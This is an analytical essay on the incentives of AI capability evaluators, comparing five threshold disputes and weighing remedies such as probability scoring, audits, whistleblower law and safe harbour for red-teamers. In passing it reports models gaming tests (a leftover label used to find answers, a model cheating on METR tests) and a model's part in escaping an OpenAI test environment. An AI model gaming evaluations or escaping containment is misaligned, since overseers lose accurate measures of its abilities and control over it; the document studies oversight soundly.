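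Irregular, an outside tester, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model found flaws in a widely deployed database and a modern mobile device, but it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. There were only seven of the hardest challenges, and a model with a one in three chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

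Irregular did not dispute OpenAI's rating, and the two sets of results are compatible. The testers used different targets, and neither account defines how well protected a "hardened" system must be. One version of the threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and a browser and an operating system may not be enough. The other version, which requires devising new attack strategies from only a general goal, fits OpenAI's laboratory tests better. A strict reader could still call the rating a false alarm, but would have to explain why the attacks in those tests didn't count.

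The precaution was burdensome because OpenAI had to move its work on Astra into more secure systems one workload at a time, and it gave priority to safety research. But most of this work came before the company confirmed the rating. In the announcement confirming it, OpenAI also said that Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release, and it released the model two days later. A small group of testers got access to its advanced hacking abilities first, and wider access for defenders was to follow.

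A precautionary determination can gradually replace the pressure not to raise an alarm with pressure to confirm it. Raising the alarm on August 6 meant asking colleagues to stop work, but by September 1, withdrawing it would have meant telling them that the delay had been unnecessary. The timing could therefore have changed the evaluators' incentives, though nothing suggests that this affected the final rating, which had strong evidence behind it.

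### The five cases compared

| Case | Who made the judgement | Alleged or possible error | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 and biology, 2024** | OpenAI's Preparedness team | Too strict a test hid a real gain | Later models reached High, but this doesn't settle the case of GPT-4 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6 and AI research, February 2026** | Anthropic, relying mainly on 16 staff | A small and subjective survey could miss a crossing | METR gave an early warning about later models |
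| **GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026** | OpenAI, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | A miss on long-range autonomy | Later models worked alone for days, but the complaint remained unproven |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026** | Anthropic | Exaggeration of its hacking ability | Epoch AI found a real jump in exploitation and an unclear gain in discovery |
| **Astra, August to September 2026** | OpenAI's leaders and experts | A miss on earlier models, or a false alarm on a strict reading | Laboratory attacks supported the rating, while an outside tester found limits |

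Critics alleged or could suspect a miss in four of the five cases and a false alarm in two, with Astra in both groups. The two sides don't agree that evaluators made an error in any of the five, so the number of accusations is better evidence of what people argued over than of whether evaluators lean toward misses or false alarms.

### Bias, uncertainty and weak tests

Random variation can lead an evaluator to make a mistake even without pressure from an employer. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below the High level because it wasn't consistent enough. On the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which luck could easily explain. GPT-5.3-Codex had a larger lead in the mock attacks, but borderline cases like this will produce errors in both directions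 even if everyone is impartial.

Weak tests also cause errors, and better statistics can't correct them. Astra's perfect score shows how a test can overestimate an ability when an AI model has seen the answers. Bova and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility. In another OpenAI test, on how proteins bind, some early versions of the AI model used a label left in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to look for. OpenAI decided to retire that test.

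A test can also make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only one of 22 challenges that OpenAI built using software similar to its internal systems, yet Sol had taken part in a real escape from an OpenAI test environment. Evaluator bias isn't needed to explain the discrepancy, since the unreleased model involved may have done the hardest part of the escape, or the challenges may understate what Sol can do.

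Biased evaluators, by contrast, would treat evidence differently depending on which conclusion it supported. Of the five cases, GPT-5.3-Codex comes closest, because OpenAI clarified its policy after the model had met the condition that critics thought required more safeguards. But one convenient interpretation is weak evidence of bias. Suppose a biased company would choose the convenient reading of an unclear rule 90% of the time and an unbiased company 50% of the time. An observer who began with even odds should put the chance of bias at 64% after one convenient reading, and at 95% after five independent ones in a row. To detect bias, outsiders would need a record of many such choices, including those that went against the company.

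OpenAI has also made technical choices that favour alarms. In 2024 its correction for multiple comparisons made a biological danger harder to detect, but by 2026 it was counting a model's refusals in biology tests as correct answers, so that safety training would not hide what the model knew. On one test, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past OpenAI's warning level of 80%. Astra passed the warning level on three of four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution, while acknowledging that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. A company whose evaluators always leaned towards an all-clear would be unlikely to count refusals this way. But earlier models already had the High safeguards for biology, so this caution added relatively little burden.

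### Why public disputes give a skewed picture

Most errors never become public disputes. When evaluators wrongly clear a model, the error goes undisputed if nobody demonstrates the danger. A false alarm can also stay hidden if the company quietly adds a filter and launches on time.

The cases that become public can give a misleading picture of which error evaluators make more often. Suppose evaluators make 20 misses and 20 false alarms. Ten of the false alarms cause public arguments because they delay launches, but only one of the misses causes a public argument. The public concludes that evaluators are far too cautious, although they err equally often in each direction. If watchdogs searched mainly for misses and companies kept false alarms private, the public could reach the opposite conclusion from the same 40 errors.

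The five cases are also unusual in that all of them come from two companies and most concern prominent models. They include more judgements about hacking than about biology, partly because outsiders can check hacking claims more easily. The cases can't show how often evaluators at other companies make mistakes, or what happens to a tester whose doubts never reach a published report.

Disputes also depend on what a company chooses to disclose. Marcus found support for his objection in an OpenAI footnote. The Midas Project could compare the GPT-5.3-Codex system card with a policy OpenAI had published, and OpenAI itself disclosed that Astra's perfect score may be inflated. A developer that published only its conclusions would give critics much less evidence, and might appear to have made fewer mistakes.

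## Ways to make the penalties more even

Career penalties do the least damage when they are proportional to the harm that false alarms and misses do to society. Most remedies try to bring the penalties closer to that proportion by punishing honest false alarms less or misses more. Another takes the yes-or-no decision away from the evaluator.

### Reporting odds instead of a verdict

If AI evaluators adopted the scheme that Tetlock and Mellers proposed for intelligence agencies, an evaluator might report a 30% chance that a model is above a capability threshold. Company leaders or a regulator would already have decided how high a probability requires safeguards. Nobody could accuse the evaluator of a false alarm over a single model, and her employer would reward her for the accuracy of her probabilities across many models.

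This works only if the scoring rule rewards honesty. Suppose she believes the chance of a crossing is p and reports r. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the same whatever she reports. The term (r − p)² is the added penalty for misreporting her belief, and it is zero only when r equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". If she believes 30%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, and a report of 10% has a worse one of 0.25. A rule based on the plain distance between report and outcome would not be proper, because a report of zero would have a better expected score (0.30) than an honest report of 30% (0.42).

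The Brier score only lightly penalizes dishonesty about small probabilities. If leaders add safeguards when the reported probability is above 5%, an evaluator who believes 8% can avoid an argument by reporting 4%. Her expected score worsens by only 0.0016, as much as if she reported 50% when she believed 54%. A logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, would penalize the move from 8% to 4% about five times as much as the move from 54% to 50%.

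When models rarely cross the threshold, it is hard to tell honest evaluators from dishonest ones. If each of ten models independently has a 5% chance of being over the threshold, there is a 60% chance that none of them is. If none is, an evaluator who reported 1% every time would outscore a colleague who honestly reported 5%.

Unresolved outcomes are a worse problem, because the rule rewards her for predicting what the company will record. Suppose the true chance of a crossing is 30%, but only one crossing in five is ever discovered and the company records the rest as safe. She then scores best on average by reporting 6%. If the company instead leaves unresolved models out of the scoring, and only one safe model in twenty is ever confirmed as safe, she scores best by reporting 63%. The way a company handles unresolved outcomes can therefore push evaluators towards either misses or false alarms.

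A company could instead score evaluators on questions that resolve within weeks, such as how many tasks a second team will get the model to complete with twice the time. This would show who understands the limits of a test, but not necessarily who best judges how close a model is to helping someone make a weapon. Barnett and Thiergart (*Declare and Justify*, 2024) note that evaluators might earn trust through a record of good forecasts about future models, but no such records exist yet. They add that developers may build only a few more generations of models before reaching dangerous ones.

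### Judging evaluators by their methods

Forecasters in the IARPA tournament did better when they were held accountable for accuracy. But an employer who rarely learns whether evaluators were right about a model crossing a capability threshold may have to judge them on whether they did the work properly.

Barnett and Thiergart's proposal could serve as a standard. They want developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and outside experts to review those justifications. To clear a model, a developer would have to show that its testers had considered every relevant route to harm, that a model which failed the practice tasks could not do the real ones, and that the testers had done enough to elicit the model's capabilities. An evaluator who met this standard would have a good defence if her call later proved wrong.

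The standard may be too strict to use everywhere. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, because testers can use better tools than ordinary users have, including versions of the model without safety training. For AI systems that act on their own, they see no current way to show that testers have found a model's true limits, so an evaluator couldn't properly clear a model of that danger. Barnett and Thiergart accept this and say regulators could halt development, but a company that didn't accept it would be tempted to weaken the standard.

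Managers may also look for faults in the method only when they dislike the result. Reviewers could avoid this by judging the method before they see the scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, suggests as one measure of quality whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Auditors could still agree because they made the same mistake, and Brundage and colleagues warn that people who must meet a target tend to pursue the target instead of the safety it stands for.

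### Choosing, paying and checking evaluators

The Gujarat reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80% by combining random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and pay for accuracy. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund, an independent body could choose who tests each model, and a second team could repeat some of the tests.

Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on an audit's result, but think this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose future work or access after a harsh finding. They suggest the money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, or a levy on the industry. They recommend none of these yet, because evidence on how well they work is limited. They find insurers promising because an insurer needs to estimate risk accurately. But an insurer pays for disasters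 and usually not for delayed launches, so it might prefer an auditor who raises too many alarms, at least until its customers left for a cheaper rival.

The small number of evaluators limits what random assignment can do. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced AI. A hacking expert can't be assigned to judge a virus protocol, and if a developer knew that only two teams could do the biology tests, it would have good reason to stay friendly with both. Some financial rules treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An AI evaluator whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and there are few frontier developers.

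Repeat testing could help even if companies still chose their evaluators. In the earlier example, the expected penalty was 0.6 for a false alarm and 0.15 for a miss, so the evaluator raised the alarm only if a crossing was at least 80% likely. Suppose a second team promptly retests a random fifth of all-clears and catches 80% of the misses among them. If each miss caught this way hurts the evaluator three times as much as an exposed false alarm, the expected penalty for a miss rises to about 0.6. She would then raise the alarm at 50%, or at 32% if the team retested half of all-clears. The benefit disappears if the second team uses the same weak methods, because it will repeat the same misses.

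American audit laws leave more of this power with the developer. A law signed on July 6, 2026 made Illinois the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer hires the auditor, and the requirement takes effect only in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

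The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would add a strong penalty for misses. The government would license independent organisations to assess the very largest developers. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate remedy, and could show that the developer was at fault for not acting. The bill does not list needless alarms among its grounds for revoking a licence.

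This could correct the pressure to please developers or overcorrect it. Suppose a verifier would lose $5 million in business by issuing a harsh report, and its licence is worth $100 million. If it has a 10% chance of losing its licence after a miss, the rule for financial auditors implies that it should raise the alarm when a crossing is at least 33% likely. If the chance of losing the licence is 90%, that threshold falls to 5%. The House referred the bill to committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there.

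### A cheap first warning

An evaluator may hesitate to stop a launch but be willing to say that a model needs a closer look. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators could set both "yellow lines", past which a developer may proceed only with extreme caution, and "red lines", at which it must stop. Google's alert thresholds and tracked levels already work somewhat like this.

A milder warning lowers the penalty for a false alarm. If an unneeded yellow warning carried an expected penalty of 0.05 instead of 0.6, and giving one protected the evaluator from blame for a miss, she would warn when a crossing was at least 25% likely instead of at least 80%.

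But the same protection could stop her from ever giving a red warning. Once a yellow warning shields her from blame, a red one adds a larger penalty and gains her nothing. Evaluators would then cluster at yellow, much as Morris's advisers cluster in the middle when they can choose from more than two messages, and leaders would learn little from the long list of yellow warnings. A company could prevent this by making every yellow warning expire after, say, three weeks. By then, the evaluators would have to withdraw it, raise it to red, or explain publicly what further test they needed.

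Graded warnings also assume that the milder danger appears first. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can show this. A model might gain the early-warning ability and the dangerous one at the same time, or gain the dangerous one without the early-warning one. In either case, an evaluator who waited for a yellow warning before considering a red one would miss the dangerous ability.

### Registering tests and publishing dissent

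Evaluators can also commit to how they will judge the results before they know which result would be welcome. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and standards for success before they see the results, as researchers in many sciences do.

Registration matters most when there are several reasonable ways to score a test. Suppose there are three, and each independently has an even chance of producing an alarm for a borderline model. An evaluator who chooses a method beforehand will report an all-clear half the time, but one who chooses after seeing the results can get whichever answer they prefer 88% of the time. METR faced such a choice when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests, and it published the estimate from each way of counting.

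A registered plan can also lock in a bad test, since nobody can foresee every way a new model might cheat or lead to harm. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry as they learn more. An evaluator who departs from her plan could publish the original with her reasons for changing it. If she published the plan too early, developers could train a model to pass the test, so she might leave a sealed copy with another organisation until the test was over.

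Publishing dissent addresses pressure inside a group. If an advisory group reported that five members thought a model was under a threshold and two thought it was over, the two would have some protection from blame for a miss, and the five would know that colleagues had warned them. Outsiders would also learn that the call was close. Brundage and colleagues ask for a weaker version, in which auditors state their reservations and record the developer's objections and their own replies.

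Publishing a dissent can be risky for the dissenters. If two members of a group of seven disagree, colleagues will often guess who they were even if the report omits their names. Lawyers may want fewer written disagreements, and leaders could choose more agreeable members next year. Signed reports carry the same risk. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign, but a signature also makes it easier to punish the person who signed.

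### Protection from retaliation

Whistleblower laws lower the penalty for raising an alarm by making some kinds of retaliation illegal. They give much less protection to an evaluator who misses a danger, because clearing a model is not a report of wrongdoing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects two kinds of report. Any employee of a covered developer may report a breach of the law, including a company's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents may also report "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Most evaluators on staff would probably qualify for this second protection, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says courts may have to decide whom it covers.

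The law protects an evaluator who turns out to be wrong if she had "reasonable cause to believe" what she reported, so an honest false alarm based on a proper test should be protected. An evaluator whose belief is honest but unreasonable can still use the anonymous reporting channel that large developers must provide, because it requires only good faith. But if someone discovers her identity and punishes her, the law protects her only if she had reasonable cause, which is a stricter standard.

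Several limits matter for threshold calls:

- A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The definition includes expert-level help with biological weapons and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It leaves out attacks that a person directs, so an evaluator who found that a model could equip a human hacker might have to rely on a breach of the company's framework instead.
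- She may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her own managers or certain colleagues. METR and journalists are not on the list, so the law would not clearly have protected conversations like those at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals.
- Contractors and outside evaluation firms get no protection.

A warning that "we can't rule out a crossing" also fits poorly under a law about specific and substantial dangers. An evaluator who raised that kind of alarm might have a stronger case if she reported that her managers had refused to take precautions required by the company's own policy.

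The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in yearly revenue above which the law counts a developer as "large". The threat of a lawsuit may deter companies more. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that covered employees in California can sue over retaliation, while the Illinois and New York frontier AI laws rule out private lawsuits. Once an employee in California shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove it would have acted the same way without the report.

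That shift matters because motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Her concerns included child safety, so even SB 53's rule on catastrophic dangers might not have covered them.

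The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, protecting contractors and their staff as well as employees, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of violations of the Act. A person who had reasonable grounds to believe a report was true is still protected if it turns out to be wrong. But the directive covers breaches of law, so a report of an alarming test result may not qualify if the developer has followed the rules.

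No general federal law in the United States protects private-sector employees who warn about dangerous but legal AI. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. It uses a reasonable-belief standard, so it too would cover honest mistakes. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, but the bill was still in committee in June 2026.

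That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say this version would cover contractors, which could help some outside testers. A draft of the broader Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the act could override state laws on frontier developers, including California's. Bills that this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027. Democrats will then take the majority, and a technology coalition has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards, as Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

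Even a strong law would cover only some career penalties. A court can examine a dismissal, but an evaluator would struggle to prove that her managers stopped inviting her to meetings because she had raised an alarm.

### Access and safe harbour for outside testers

An outside researcher may break a developer's terms of service by trying to make its model misbehave. The company can then close her account or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith, public-interest research from legal action if researchers followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts.

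Their main condition is that the company must not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Otherwise it could treat research as abuse because the findings were embarrassing. When they wrote, Meta's and Anthropic's rules left that decision to the companies.

Brundage and colleagues would extend protection to auditors. A developer might sue over an honest report that lowered its share price, and most auditors have far less money than the companies they assess. Auditors could reasonably refuse to examine the most dangerous models, where an outside opinion is most useful. But broad immunity would also remove the penalty for carelessly declaring a model safe, so Brundage and colleagues want to protect only auditors who follow accepted standards and to ensure that someone remains liable for harm. Developers could promise much of this in contracts without a new law.

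The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than safe harbour, which doesn't give anyone access to a model before release. Developers who sign the code must undergo independent external evaluations, including after release. Signing is voluntary, but it helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed by January 2026, and the requirement applies only to the extent that signatories can find qualified evaluators. Developers could therefore use a shortage of evaluators as an excuse to avoid external evaluation.

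According to PolicyRisk's summary, the FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to be assessed by licensed organisations at least every six months, with timely access to unredacted material. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the earlier draft also shielded these verifiers from liability. Guaranteed access protects outside testing as a whole, but if a developer may choose its verifier, an organisation that writes a harsh report can still lose its next contract.

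Access also creates security risks. If each person who can see a secret model has a one in a thousand chance of leaking or losing something important in a year, admitting 50 outsiders adds about a 5% yearly chance of a leak or loss. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors at the company's offices, or using AI systems to summarise it. Both methods reduce the risk, but on-site review leaves the developer in control of the building, and AI summaries can contain mistakes. The auditors' files need protection too, because the answers to a biology test may be dangerous.

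### People and organisations

A remedy may protect an organisation without protecting its staff, or the reverse.

| Remedy | Whose penalties it changes |
|---|---|
| Scoring probabilities or methods | Mainly the individual's, through pay and promotion |
| Assigned evaluators and pooled payment | The outside organisation's |
| Repeat tests | Both, if the employer can trace a miss to a person |
| Graded warnings and published dissent | Mainly the individual's |
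| Registered tests | Both |
| Whistleblower law | The individual's |
| Safe harbour | Both, for outside testers |
| Guaranteed access | The outside organisation's |

Reforms that change only an organisation's penalties depend on how it treats its own staff. The same heavy fine for misses could lead one company to reward staff for delaying launches and another to discourage written warnings. A common fund that pays METR does not directly benefit an internal evaluator at a company. Even with full protection from dismissal, a METR employee could still soften a report to keep her organisation's access.

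### Evaluators with nothing to lose

One objection to these protections is that evaluators who are never penalized for mistakes may stop trying to avoid them. An evaluator with a guaranteed fee and no fear of dismissal could run only a few easy tests. She could also raise alarms freely because she dislikes the company or enjoys the attention, since the delay would harm others and not her.

The worked example gives a rough idea of the trade-off. A careful evaluator with a d of 2 caused 261 units of social cost when the penalty for a false alarm was four times the penalty for a miss. Suppose protection removes that pressure but makes her so careless that d falls to 1. If she then uses the best cut-off, the social cost falls to 76 units. Treating every model as dangerous without testing it would cause 80 units, so her tests would hardly be worth running.

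Alarmism does less harm in the same example. An evaluator who fears misses five times too much raises the harm to society only from 48 units to 60. But the example assumes that a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the two were equally harmful, the same caution would cause about 58 units of harm, compared with about 11 at the best cut-off for that case.

Protection works better if it covers honest errors but not poor work. California's test of reasonable cause and Brundage and colleagues' conditions on safe harbour both make this distinction. Someone still has to judge whether the evaluator's work was good enough, and if her own managers make that judgement, they can use it to punish an alarm they dislike.
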